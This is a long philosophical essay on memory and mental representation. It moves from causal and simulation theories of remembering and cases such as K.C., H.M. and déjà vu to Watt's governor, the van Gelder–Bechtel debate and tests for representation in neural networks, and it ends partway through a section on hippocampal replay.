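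A more serious problem is whether the painter's image can be wrong about the farm. Suppose the real farmhouse had a green door and he paints it red. His parents will call this a mistake, but his task was to invent a farmyard, and either color would do. Hoerl discusses a similar example from the philosopher R. F. Holland, in which someone tries to make up a Norman castle but pictures Caernarvon Castle, having forgotten that he once went there. He fails at his task, but only because he has copied a real castle, and a less accurate picture might have been a better invention. If what a person is trying to do sets the standard of correctness, the painter's image isn't wrong about the farm, just as a clock's stroke isn't wrong about earlier strokes.

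The standard might instead come from the trace's function. If brains keep traces of scenes because accurate traces help to guide later behaviour, a trace that turns green into red has failed to serve that function, whatever the painter is trying to do. Philosophers who explain representation by biological function could therefore say that his state stands for the farm without his knowing it. Someone who thinks that remembering requires felt pastness can agree, and add that the painter represents the farm but not as past. This reply gives up the stronger claim that representing the farm also requires felt pastness.

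J. O. Urmson, whom Hoerl also discusses, offered a comparison that explains why people disagree about the painter. A philosopher groans and ruffles his hair in arguments, as his old teacher did, but indignantly denies mimicking him. We can still say he mimics his teacher unconsciously, but then we are explaining what caused the resemblance, not describing something he set out to do. Urmson thought "recollect" has the same two uses. The painter recollects the farm in the causal sense, but he is not engaged in recollecting it.

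Another of Martin and Deutscher's examples is better evidence against the stronger claim. A man who cannot visualise or describe swimming strokes tries to remember how he once saw someone dog-paddle. He gets into the water and experiments until he suddenly gets it right and exclaims, "Aha, that's it!" His earlier attempts were already about the stroke he had seen, because he was trying to reproduce it and got it wrong. He knew all along that he was trying to recall something past, but only the last attempt gave him the feeling that the stroke had returned.

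### Does the event have to leave its own trace?

The causal theory also requires a remembered event to leave a trace that stays distinct enough to connect the memory with that event. Robins argues that the kind of trace many memory scientists now favour does not stay distinct enough. On their model, the brain stores a memory as a pattern of connections between features, and similar events share connections. A birthday dinner might connect "party", "birthday", "wine" and "restaurant". Later evenings in restaurants or with wine change some of the same connections. When the person tries to recall the party and thinks of wine, this may result more from other parties than from that one. The answer may be right, but the stored connections don't show whether it came from the dinner, from similar evenings or from a friend's later report. Robins concludes that a philosopher cannot accept both such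 traces and the causal theory, because the theory has to distinguish remembering from relearning.

A causal theorist could reply that the dinner contributed to the present state, even if nobody can now isolate its contribution. The state would then be causally connected to the dinner but might carry little information about it. If the person would have thought of wine whether or not there was any at the dinner, we can learn little about the dinner from that thought.

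Kourken Michaelian, one of the causal theorists whom Robins criticises, later gave up the requirement that the event leave a trace. In *Mental Time Travel* (2016) he proposed the simulation theory, which holds that remembering is a way of imagining one's past. On this theory, a person remembers an event if the representation is produced by a properly working system for constructing episodes, and if that system aims to represent an event from the person's own past. The information may come from the event itself or from similar events, general knowledge or other people. Michaelian relied partly on evidence that recalling the past and imagining the future use much of the same brain machinery.

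On the simulation theory, Kent may come to remember his first accident if his brain uses Gray's report in the right way to construct a representation of it. Many philosophers would take this as a reason to reject the theory. The painter is trying to invent something, so on this theory he probably does not count as remembering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on how people construct their memories has intensified the debate over the causal theory. Neither theory includes a feeling of pastness in its definition of remembering. The causal theory connects a representation to an event through what produced the representation, and the simulation theory connects them through what the system is trying to represent.

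### Presenting an event as past

The Canadian psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the term "episodic memory" in 1972 for memory of particular past events, gave awareness a central role. He used the word "autonoetic", or self-knowing, for a person's awareness of an event as part of their own past. He thought this awareness gives remembering a flavour that perceiving, imagining and dreaming lack.

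Tulving's best-known evidence came from K.C., a man who had severe amnesia after an accident. In a passage that Hoerl quotes, Tulving reports that K.C. knew his date of birth and the make and colour of a car he had once owned, and could find his parents' summer cottage on a map of Ontario. But he could not recollect anything he had personally experienced, whether it had happened once or many times.

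K.C. supports Tulving's distinction between remembering events and knowing facts, but he is a counterexample to the stronger claim that representing something past requires a sense of its re-occurrence. His belief about the old car is about something past and could be wrong, yet he has no sense of having come across the car before. If he thinks of it as a car he used to own, he also presents it as past. So presenting something as past differs from presenting it as something one has met before.

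Hoerl thinks that recollection presents events as past, and he attributes this to a kind of causal reasoning rather than a special feeling. The man who used to live in Paris knows that he has since lived elsewhere, and he thinks of his visits to the Louvre as belonging to a time that is over and as events that will not happen again in the same way. Holland used the term "memory indicator" for any mark by which people are supposed to tell a memory from an imagining, such as Hume's liveliness or Russell's familiarity. Hoerl agrees with Holland and Urmson that we do not usually need such a mark, because we know whether we are trying to remember or to make something up.

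Hoerl contrasts this with a simpler proposal by James Russell and his colleagues. On their view, episodic memory re-creates an experience from a particular viewpoint and in an order the person cannot choose, and this gives a basic sense that the earlier events are over. Hoerl replies with the example of someone trying to loosen a rusty screw, who pictures it turning to work out which way is clockwise. The picture must have a viewpoint and a fixed order to be useful, but it does not represent anything as past. A person can therefore know that one event comes before another without knowing that both are over.

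Hoerl's account improves on James's because it explains what someone understands when they place an event in the past. But the same reasoning applies to events a person has only heard about, such as James's example of the battle of Waterloo. So it can explain the pastness of a remembered event, but not the person's sense of having been there. The account may also be too demanding for animals and young children, who could have states about past things without being able to reason this way.

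Mitchell (2026), in *The Sensory Dimension of Episodic Recollection*, argues that pastness is part of the experience of remembering itself. Someone who remembers last summer's sunset on the Greek island of Ios is aware of its deep red colour but does not seem to see it again. Mitchell starts from M. G. F. Martin's idea that recollection represents the earlier experience of seeing. He argues that this is not enough, because a person can think about yesterday's experience of a red ball without the thought having any sensory quality. He adds that recollection presents its object as "absent-qua-past". The person is aware that she is not seeing the sunset and that she cannot see it now because it is over. When she imagines a sunset, by contrast, she could still see it one day.

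Mitchell considers the objection that she may be looking at a very similar sunset while she remembers. He replies that she still cannot have last summer's particular sunset again. He does not suppose that people think about this in philosophical terms, and he describes their awareness as a background sense of what is no longer possible. He thinks Tulving and Bertrand Russell were describing this sense when they wrote of a special feeling in memory.

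But a sense of impossibility can't be enough for remembering, because someone who pictures Napoleon at Waterloo may also be aware that she will never see him there. More importantly, Mitchell holds that the sunset seems out of reach because the person represents it as past, so he still has to explain how she does that. His proposal is more convincing as a description of conscious recollection than as an explanation of it. It also doesn't settle whether the painter's image is about the farm, since the painter isn't consciously recollecting anything.

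### Effects of the past without recognition

Experiments with patients and healthy volunteers show that past experience can have lasting effects without awareness of this kind. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of the inner temporal lobes on both sides of the brain of H.M., a young man with severe epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could form almost no new memories of events, but the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1962 that he could still learn a skill. She asked him to trace a star by drawing a line between its double outlines while he saw his hand and the star only in a mirror. People make many errors at first because the mirror reverses some movements.

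H.M. practised the task ten times a day for three days. He made roughly thirty errors on his first attempt and very few by the end, and he kept much of his improvement from one day to the next. Yet he didn't remember having done it before. Milner later recalled that after many attempts he told her it was easier than he had expected. He noticed the ease but didn't take it as a sign of earlier practice.

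Tulving, Schacter and Stark (1982), in *Priming effects in word-fragment completion are independent of recognition memory*, found a related separation in healthy people. They showed a list of 96 words to 24 volunteers aged 17 to 33. An hour later, and again seven days later, they tested whether the volunteers recognised words from the list and whether they could complete word fragments, such as A--A--IN for "assassin". The volunteers completed more fragments when the solution had been on the list, an effect called priming. Recognition became much less accurate over the week, but priming did not change. Priming was also as large for words the volunteers judged "new" as for those they judged "old".

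Priming was no greater for words people called "old" than for words they called "new", so feelings of familiarity are unlikely to have produced it. If people had used such feelings to complete the fragments, priming should have been greater for the words that felt familiar enough to call "old". Some people may still have found some of the "new" words faintly familiar, since a choice between "old" and "new" is a crude measure of feelings.

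In 1985 Graf and Schacter called the memory people show on such tests implicit, and the memory they show in recall and recognition explicit. They argued that the two differ fundamentally, partly because many experimental changes affect them differently. But the separation is not complete. In some experiments on newly learned word pairs, priming for the pairs appeared only in people who noticed that the test contained words they had studied.

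The performance of H.M. and the volunteers shows that their brains contained and used information from earlier experience, which refutes the idea that past experience affects us only when we recognise it. But it does not show that a state can be about the past without a sense of re-occurrence. A volunteer who writes "assassin" can be wrong about the fragment but not about the list, because the answer is not a claim about the list. If the word comes to mind for some other reason, it still completes the fragment correctly. Similarly, if H.M.'s skill does not fit the mirror, he has not made a mistake about yesterday's practice, because using the skill involves no claim about that practice.

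### Familiarity, recollection and ownership

When people recognise something, they may only find it familiar, or they may also recollect where they met it. In an example from the psychologist George Mandler, a passenger on a bus finds a man familiar and is sure he has seen him before, but cannot place him. Eventually the passenger recollects that the man is the butcher from the supermarket.

In 1985 Tulving introduced a way of studying this difference. People study a list of words and later pick out the ones they recognise. For each, they say they "remember" it if some detail of the earlier occasion comes back to them, and "know" it if they recognise it without any such detail. John Gardiner found in 1988 that people "remembered" more words after thinking about their meaning than after thinking about their sound, while the number they "knew" hardly changed. This suggests that the two answers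 have different sources. Critics reply that people may say "remember" when a single memory signal is strong and "know" when it is weaker. In 1990 Gardiner and Java found that people "remembered" more real words but "knew" more invented ones. A single signal explains this less easily, though people may apply different standards to real and invented words.

A "know" judgement is about the past, because it is wrong if the word was not on the list. But the person is answering a question about an earlier list, so the question supplies part of the reference to the past. Familiarity helps the person answer. Without the question, the same feeling might lead only to a vague liking for the word, or to the mistaken belief that it is common.

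A person can lose parts of remembering other than familiarity and recollection. Stanley Klein and Shaun Nichols (2012) described R.B., who injured his head when a car hit his bicycle. He could still recall scenes from his life and knew that they came from his own past, but they did not feel like his own. He could picture himself as a child on a beach with his family, but compared this to looking at a photograph of someone else's holiday. Over the following months, he began to feel that some of the memories were his again.

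R.B.'s image of the beach was about his childhood, and he knew that the scene was past, but he had lost the feeling that James called "warmth and intimacy". Klein's later standard requires a feeling of reacquaintance, so by that standard R.B. was not remembering. The evidence is limited to one man's description of his experience, and he might have known some of these scenes partly from photographs or family stories. Taken at face value, the case shows that a person can know that a scene is past, and that he was in it, without feeling that it belongs to him.

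### Déjà vu

In déjà vu, people have a sense of re-occurrence without having met the present scene before. *Déjà Vu*, a paper on its possible basis in the brain, describes it as an inappropriate impression that the present is familiar from an undefined past. In one survey of students, only 10% said they had never had it, and 56% said they had had it in the preceding month. People often report that the present scene matches an earlier one in every detail, but they can't say when the earlier occasion was and have no idea what comes next.

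The paper hypothesises that a brain system for familiarity becomes active on its own. This system includes the parahippocampal gyrus, whereas recollection depends on the neighbouring hippocampus. The hippocampus and the front of the brain still work normally, so the person can realise that the feeling of familiarity is an illusion.

Evidence from epilepsy fits the hypothesis but is weak. In one study, researchers recorded seizure activity in the parahippocampal gyrus in four of the six patients who reported déjà vu and in two of the ten who had other symptoms, such as hallucinations. With so few patients, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

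An experiment by Anne Cleary and her colleagues (2012) supports James's suspicion that an indistinct memory can cause déjà vu. Volunteers went through scenes in virtual reality, and new scenes produced déjà vu more often when they had the same layout as an earlier scene that the person failed to recall. Even then, the volunteer had not been in the new scene before, so an impression of having been there is wrong.

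Déjà vu therefore has content that can be wrong, namely that this has happened before. But if no earlier event caused the feeling, it isn't about any particular past event. The same is true of Antipheron's false memories, though he believed them, while a person with déjà vu usually knows the feeling is mistaken.

### Which of the two claims survives?

The stronger claim is false, because the swimmer's failed attempts and K.C.'s belief about his old car are both about something past, and neither involves a sense that it has returned. The painter is a less certain counterexample, because whether his image can be wrong about the farm depends on whether it is judged by his own purpose or by the function of his memory.

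The weaker claim is closer to the truth, but it needs amending. A state presents something as past only if something marks it as past for the person who has the state, but that mark need not be a sense of re-occurrence. K.C. can use a description, such as "the car I used to own", and the swimmer knows that he is trying to reproduce a stroke he saw before. People need a sense of re-occurrence only to present something as met before, as when a passenger on a bus recognises a face. Even this sense can be a judgement that guides what the person does next, with or without the feeling of ownership that R.B. lost.

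## The steam-engine governor: responding to what is present and standing in for what is absent

Neither the causal theory of memory nor the simulation theory explains what makes an internal state stand for anything. Philosophers have debated that question using a much simpler system, the governor that James Watt added to his steam engines in 1788. Its parts are visible and nobody supposes that it thinks, so people who disagree about whether it represents anything must disagree about what representation is.

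### How the governor works

A steam engine turned a heavy flywheel, which drove the machines in a mill. Whenever workers started or stopped a machine, the load on the engine changed, and so did its speed. Watt kept the speed nearly steady with a device that millers already used in windmills. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. The faster the spindle spins, the farther the arms swing out and up. A linkage connects them to a valve in the steam pipe. When the engine speeds up, the rising arms partly close the valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. When the engine slows, the arms drop and open the valve.

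The philosopher Tim van Gelder, who made the governor famous in cognitive science, described the movement of the arms with this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the speed of the engine, and n is the gearing, so nω is the speed of the spindle. In the other terms, l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures the friction at the hinges. The first term on the right comes from the spinning, which drives the arms outwards. The second comes from the arms' weight, which pulls them down, and the third comes from friction, which resists movement either way.

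Once the arms have settled at an angle, the spinning and the weight must balance, and the angle depends only on the speed:

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

Arms half a metre long settle at about 28° when the spindle turns 45 times a minute, at 44° when it turns 50 times and at 60° when it turns 60 times. At any speed below about 42 turns a minute, they hang straight down.

### Does the angle represent the speed?

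In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary one that does the same job by computation. The computational governor measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. This governor needs internal states that record its measurements. Watt's governor has no separate steps, since its parts all change continuously and at the same time. Van Gelder suggested that minds may resemble Watt's device more than the computational one. He thought it a mistake to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, though he admitted that it is tempting to say so.

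Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answered van Gelder's arguments in turn. Van Gelder had pointed out that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replied that they describe a representation without using the word. The flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle, which a linkage can use, and anyone who doesn't understand the governor has to learn this first.

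Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agreed, and said that a representation also needs a user, another part of the system that relies on the state because it carries information. In the governor, the valve and its linkage are the user.

Van Gelder also argued that the angle does not even correlate properly with the speed. The arms take time to move, so the angle lags behind whenever the speed is changing, yet it still controls the valve. An arm at 44° may be on its way up to 60°. Bechtel replied that the angle then briefly misrepresents the speed, as representations can. This reply works only if something other than correlation makes the angle represent the present speed. For Bechtel, that is the function Watt designed the arms to perform.

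Van Gelder thought his best argument was that the arm angle and the engine speed continually determine each other, a relationship "much more subtle and complex" than one thing standing for another. But a state can stand for something that it also helps to change. When a driver sees from the speedometer that she is going too fast and brakes, the reading has led her to change the speed it shows.

Bechtel's arguments are stronger in these exchanges, but it is still doubtful what the word "representation" adds once we have the equations. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) raise this doubt in *What does it mean to represent?* with a row of falling dominoes. The third tile falls because the second one does, and saying that the second represents the fall of the first explains nothing further. The angle of the governor's arms likewise seems enough to explain why the valve is half closed, but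 it doesn't explain why the engine runs steadily. If the arms rose and fell regardless of the engine's speed, they would move the valve just as easily, but the speed would wander. To explain the governor's success, we have to mention the relation between angle and speed, whereas the dominoes have no comparable success to explain.

### Standing in for what is absent

Even if the angle represents the speed, the speed is acting on the arms at that moment. The philosopher John Haugeland had proposed in 1991 that representation is for cases where a system must adjust its behaviour to things that are not reliably present to it. The system can do so if something inside it stands in for those things and guides its behaviour in their place. Haugeland also required the stand-in to belong to a general scheme that could represent other things in the same way. On this view the governor does not need representations,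 because the speed is always available as long as the spindle is connected.

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994) used a similar idea to argue that van Gelder and others had drawn too broad a lesson from simple devices. They called some problems "representation-hungry". These include reasoning about things that are absent, do not exist or might have happened, such as planning next week's journey, and picking out things that share no simple physical feature, such as all the valuable objects in a room. A governor solves neither kind of problem, so its success does not show that minds can do without representations. Facchin (2026) says in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* that opponents of representation have tried to meet this challenge in several ways but have not convinced its supporters.

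The challenge is strong but not conclusive, because a person can deal with an absent thing by using a present one. In James Mill's example, a man knots his handkerchief to remember an errand. But the knot helps him only if he can work out from it what he has to do, and that ability still needs explaining.

Clark and Rick Grush (1999) described a mechanism that could supply a stand-in. When someone reaches quickly for a cup, signals from the arm reach the brain too late to guide the movement. If the brain also sends a copy of its command to an inner model of the arm, the model can predict where the arm is now, and the brain can steer by the prediction. Grush developed this idea into a general theory in 2004. The brain can also run the model while the body is at rest, and Grush took this to be what happens when people imagine moving.

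Engineers use a similar method, the Kalman filter, to combine a model's prediction with a measurement:

estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The number K sets how far the measurement corrects the prediction. Suppose a governor contained a model of its engine, and the model predicted 52 turns a minute from the recent steam supply while the measured speed was 50. If K were one half, the estimate would be 51. If the measuring device failed, K could drop to zero, and the governor could continue for a while on the model's predictions alone. Watt's governor has no such model. If the drive to its spindle breaks, the arms fall, the valve opens wide and the engine races.

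Decoupling is a state's ability to function while the thing it stands for is not acting on the system. The engine model has this ability, unlike the arms of Watt's governor. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya consider decoupling the key to representation because it explains both how people can think about the past and how they can be wrong. They argue that if a state occurred only when its object caused it, the explanation would not need to mention the object, just as we can explain why the last domino fell without mentioning the first.

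### Is decoupling necessary?

Perception seems to be a counterexample to the view that representation requires its object to be absent. A woman who sees a cup on the table represents the cup, even though it is acting on her eyes the whole time.

Defenders of decoupling can answer that a state only has to be able to work without its object, even if it never does. Grush's theory supports this answer, since he held that perception uses inner models to predict and interpret what the senses deliver. The woman's perceptual state would then be a state of a model that can also run when the cup is out of sight.

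This answer suits people better than frogs. Certain cells in a frog's retina fire when a small dark shape moves across its view, and the frog snaps at what is usually a fly. The cells also fire at dots moving on a screen, in which case they still trigger the snap but the frog catches nothing. Firing by mistake is therefore different from successfully guiding behaviour towards something out of reach, and the frog's cells may be capable only of the first. Anyone who counts them as representing flies must hold that the possibility of error is enough for representation. That seems reasonable for a state about present things, but a state cannot stand in for a hidden toy unless it can guide a search while the toy stays hidden.

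### When a state outlasts its cause

A state can also outlast its cause without standing in for anything. Suppose the governor's hinges are very stiff and the engine stops. The spinning term in van Gelder's equation drops to zero, and only weight and friction act on the arms. If the friction constant r is 100 per second, half-metre arms near the bottom of their swing lose a little over 60% of their remaining angle every five seconds. For some time, then, the arms are still raised because the engine was running earlier.

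When stiff hinges hold the governor's arms up after the engine stops, the angle of the arms merely persists. It carries information about the past, since anyone who knew how stiff the hinges were and when the engine stopped could calculate how fast it had been going. But the angle still keeps the valve partly closed, as it would if the engine were turning, so the governor is not using the angle as a record of an earlier speed. If the angle represents anything, it misrepresents the present speed.

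Persistence becomes useful when a person or system needs information about the past. A maximum thermometer contains a marker that the rising mercury pushes up and leaves behind when it falls. The marker persists much as a governor's stiff arm does, but a gardener reads it to find out how hot the day became. A cool evening doesn't make the reading wrong, but knocking the marker upwards would.

A lasting state can also stand for something hidden if new evidence changes it in the right way. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya built a small simulated network with a "salt" unit. The sight of white grains activates the unit, which then keeps itself active. If the network then receives the signal for tasting without the one for saltiness, error units become active and inhibit the salt unit. The governor has no comparable mechanism for correcting an arm that sinks too slowly.

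When a state continues after an object disappears, it may be standing in for the object or merely persisting. Researchers can test this by having the hidden object change. If a ball rolls behind a screen, a state that stands in for it should change as the ball moves, whereas one that merely persists stays as it was, as in a video network that copies the last view. When the hidden object stays still, both explanations predict the same thing, so researchers might instead give the animal or network a clue that somebody has taken the object away and see whether the state changes. A state that disappears completely and later returns has not merely persisted, although James's argument about the clock shows that returning is not enough to make it memory.

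### What the angle is about

The arms also show why correlation cannot settle what a state stands for. An engine under a heavy load needs more steam, so the valve must stay wider open and the arms must hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs a little more slowly. In steady running, each load therefore has its own speed and arm angle, and a mill owner could read both the load and the speed from the arms. The angle also correlates with the speed of the spindle and the flow of steam.

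The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed in 1987 how serious this difficulty is. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog. Light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina also help to cause the state, so causation alone doesn't explain why the state is about the dog rather than the light or the image. If a horse in poor light sometimes causes the same state, we could say that the state stands for dogs and is wrong about the horse. But we could also say that it stands for dogs or horses in poor light, and is therefore correct. This is called the disjunction problem because the second content has the form "this or that". The governor has the same problem, since a slipping drive belt lowers its arms just as a slow engine does. If a low angle means "slow engine or slipping belt", it is correct in both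 cases.

Many philosophers answer that a state stands for what it has the function of standing for. Fred Dretske grounded representation in information, but required the state to have the function of carrying that information. Ruth Millikan looked instead to the part of the system that uses the state. Bechtel, who follows her on this point, describes a radiation-leak detector that gives only false alarms because no leak ever occurs. Its alarms still represent leaks, although they have never correlated with one. By either standard, the governor's arms represent the engine's speed because Watt put them there to keep the speed steady. A low angle caused by a slipping belt defeats this purpose.

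A cell's function does not always settle what the cell represents. Frogs' ancestors survived because their cells responded to flies, but also because those cells responded to small dark moving things, which were usually flies. Bechtel concludes from the frog's behaviour that the cells detect bugs. A critic could answer that the behaviour fits a detector of small dark shapes just as well. The choice between these descriptions depends on whether we say the cells helped by finding food or by picking out shapes, and evolution favoured both at once.

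### Can training supply a function?

Some philosophers object to explaining representation by functions that come from evolution or design, because such functions depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp accidentally produces an exact duplicate of a man. The duplicate behaves as the man would but has no evolutionary past, so on a strict reading of Millikan's theory, nothing in its head represents anything.

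Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya object to historical functions for another reason. They argue that the history of a frog's cells lies outside the frog, so it cannot affect what the frog does now, and only an outside observer can know it. In their view, a system represents something only if it could discover its own error, as a man who mistakes a rope for a snake may find that it doesn't move. But Dretske had distinguished what triggers a movement from what explains why one part moves another. The rise of the arms makes the valve close today, while the valve is connected to the arms because Watt knew that their angle would indicate the speed. That history explains the connection even though it doesn't act on the valve now.

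Nicholas Shea thinks functions can come from learning as well as from evolution and design. As Landau and Keren explain, he accepts that Davidson's duplicate would at first have no settled representations. Once it has learned from its successes and failures, and the useful patterns have become stable, its internal states can represent things. The same could be true of artificial neural networks, whose training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. If a pattern of activations survives training because it carries information that improves the output, it has acquired something like a function.

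How definite that function is depends on the training. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya describe a network that classifies faces by age and labels a young face "old" because it has painted wrinkles. In their view, the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it correctly responded to wrinkles. If training rewarded it for giving people's real ages, we can say that it failed at what it was trained to do. But if every wrinkled face in the training data belonged to an old person, training could have preserved an internal state that tracked either wrinkles or age. Including young faces with painted wrinkles, labelled "young", would separate the two. What a network's states stand for may therefore depend on which examples its training happened to include.

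### Ramsey's detectors

William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that cognitive scientists wrongly apply the word "representation" to many internal states. A cell that reliably fires when an edge appears, and so makes other cells fire, is only a detector. Ramsey compares it to the firing pin of a gun. The pin sets off the cartridge when someone pulls the trigger, but we don't explain how a gun works by saying that the pin represents the trigger.

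Ramsey thought maps and models have a better claim to be representations. In an example he developed from Robert Cummins's work, a car finds its way round an S-shaped track because a pin attached to its steering follows an S-shaped groove inside the car. Because the groove has the same shape as the track, it steers the car correctly round a bend that the car has not touched. If the groove had the wrong shape, the car would crash. Philosophers call an internal structure that guides action in this way an S-representation. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (2023) presents this account as giving sufficient but not necessary conditions for representation, so a state that fails them may still represent in some other way.

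The governor's arm passes on an effect, as the firing pin does, but it can take many angles. These angles have the same order as the engine's speeds, and the valve's response depends on that order. The arms therefore have a little of the structure that Ramsey admired, though unlike the groove they cannot change before the thing they track does. Ramsey's complaint is strongest against claims about absent things. If a researcher finds a cell that responds to toys and calls it a representation of the toy, the finding does not show that the cell could guide a search once the toy has gone.

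### Harding's three conditions

Harding turned these philosophical ideas into conditions that researchers can test in a neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate them with a test for each. A pattern of activations represents a property Z of the input if:

1. *Information.* The pattern carries enough information about Z for a probe to read Z from it.
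2. *Use.* The network uses this information in its task, so that removing it makes the performance worse.
3. *Misrepresentation.* The pattern can be wrong about Z. If researchers take activations from an input that has Z and insert them while the network processes one that lacks it, the network becomes more likely to treat the second input as having Z.

All three tests can be applied to the governor, with the speed of the engine as Z. The test for information can be done by painting a scale behind the arms, from which anyone can read the speed. The scale is useless below 42 turns of the spindle a minute and lags slightly whenever the speed is changing, but is otherwise accurate.

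We can test whether the governor uses information about the engine's speed by disconnecting its spindle from the flywheel and having a separate motor spin it at speeds that vary randomly over the usual range. The valve then opens and closes as much as before, but independently of the engine's speed, and the engine no longer runs steadily. Since the valve still moves and only the information is gone, this shows that the governor was using the information. Clamping the arms is a less conclusive test. The engine then slows and stays slow when a machine in the mill starts up, but this might be only because the valve cannot move.

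The governor misrepresents the engine's speed if the motor spins the spindle 60 times a minute while the engine is running slowly. The arms rise to 60° and close the valve, although the engine needs more steam. The governor responds to a slow engine as if it were fast, so by Harding's conditions it represents the speed, as Bechtel claimed.

The third test is weaker than it looks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the condition to mean that researchers can intervene on the state, but researchers can also push a firing pin without pulling the trigger. The experiment shows that the valve closes when the arms are misplaced, but we count this as a mistake because the arms' function is to keep the speed steady.

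Harding includes the third condition, which Yetman leaves out, because she wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. Yetman answers that neither explains anything on its own, so we need not look for the possibility of error when identifying a representation. Yetman also thinks that a general account should not tie representation to a particular task, as Harding's use condition does, though this is not a serious fault in a tool for research on language. The third condition matters little while the governor is tracking a running engine. It matters more once the engine stops, because the stiff arm and the thermometer's marker both carry information about the past but differ in what would make them wrong.

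### Information, format and causal structure

Scientists who use the word "representation" often have only some of these conditions in mind. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use it. They do not rank the levels, since each suits different research. The retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but later stages of the brain must process that information before they can use it easily. Similarly, the motion of the governor's flywheel carries all the information there is about its speed, but only the arms put that information in a form that can move a valve.

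Baker and colleagues also list what the first level leaves out. Someone who puts on glasses that reverse left and right will reach for things in the wrong place. Her visual states carry as much information as before, so the amount of information cannot explain her mistake. At this level, green leaves also represent past sunshine, because they carry information about it. Much of what looks like memory in a brain or a network may likewise only carry information about the past.

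Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a more exact account of what it means for a system to use its states in a certain way. They start with a circuit that receives four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate determines whether the first two inputs match, another whether the last two match, and a final gate whether those two answers agree. They then describe a small neural network that computes the same function with real numbers. Two of its units together correspond to the first gate, though no single unit does, because the two units' values are equal exactly when the first two inputs match.

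The network implements the circuit if interventions on the two have corresponding effects. A researcher can record the values of the two units on an input whose first pair matches and insert them while the network processes an input whose first pair does not. The network's output should then be the one that the circuit gives when someone switches its first gate to "match". In general, if τ translates states of the network L into states of the circuit H, and ω translates interventions, then for every permitted intervention i

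τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result should give the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the circuit with it.

Interventions narrow down what a state is about. If an outside motor holds the engine at a fixed speed while the load changes, the arms stay where they are. The angle therefore depends on the load only through the speed, which the correlation alone did not show. But the flywheel acts on the arms only through the spindle, and this experiment can't show whether the angle is about the flywheel or the spindle. The choice of translation also matters. A device that stores whether the first pair matches, together with the final answer, can be redescribed as storing whether each pair matches, because each description can be calculated from the other. Geiger and colleagues warn that if we allow translations too freely,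 we will find too many representations.

Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the popular "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as large networks improve, their internal representations become more alike because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence comes from comparing which inputs each network treats as similar. If two networks both give similar activations to pictures of cats and dogs, and different ones to pictures of cars, they are aligned to that extent. Landau and Keren reply that this shows the networks organise their inputs in similar ways, but not what any of their states stands for. Identical governors on a steam engine and a windmill could go through exactly the same angles, though one set of arms would be tracking a flywheel and the other a mill.

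They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger networks offer more chances for accidental similarity. Correcting for this removed much of the reported alignment, though the networks' more local patterns still matched to some extent. The same caution applies to comparisons of one network or brain at two times, where a close match is evidence only that a state has recurred.

### The governor's past

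The governor's arms return to 44° whenever the engine returns to the same speed, so their state recurs. To test whether it also represents the past, we can apply Harding's conditions with Z as the engine's speed ten seconds ago. When the engine runs steadily, the angle carries plenty of information about that earlier speed simply because the speed has hardly changed. We can find out whether the governor uses this information by bringing the engine to 50 turns a minute once from a slower speed and once from a faster one. After the arms settle, the valve is in the same position both times. If the arms are stiff, the valve's position does depend on the earlier speed while they are still moving, but this makes the governor worse at its job, and oiling the hinges would improve it. The governor also isn't failing at anything when its angle doesn't match the speed of ten seconds ago.

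The governor also has nothing that marks the present speed as a repetition, since it responds to the hundredth rise of the arms just as it did to the first. An engineer could change this by adding a ratchet that advances one tooth whenever the arms reach 60° and shuts off the steam at the third tooth. The governor would then respond differently to the third rise because two others had come before it, which is a very simple functional sense of re-occurrence. If the ratchet slipped, the count would be wrong, but what it would be wrong about depends on why the engineer wanted it. If the purpose was to limit wear on the engine, the count may stand for the present condition of the parts rather than the earlier rises. Whether the count should reset when somebody fits new parts would help decide between the two.

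## Re-excited memory cells in rodents

The governor's arms return to an earlier angle only when the engine drives them there, but in rats and mice, some brain cells that fired while the animal ran through a place fire again while it rests or sleeps. Researchers can record this recurrence cell by cell and trigger it with light. They can therefore test directly whether re-exciting the same cells is enough to represent the past, a claim James denied in his argument with Maudsley.

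### Place cells and replay

Many cells in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. A rat running along a track passes through these parts one after another, so its place cells fire in a regular order. When the rat later pauses or sleeps, some of these cells fire in that order again, compressed into about a tenth of a second. This is called replay, and it usually happens during sharp-wave ripples, which are short bursts of electrical activity that oscillate 150 to 250 times a second.

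A common way to measure the match between the two orders is a rank correlation. If n cells fire, and d is the difference between a cell's position in one order and its position in the other, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

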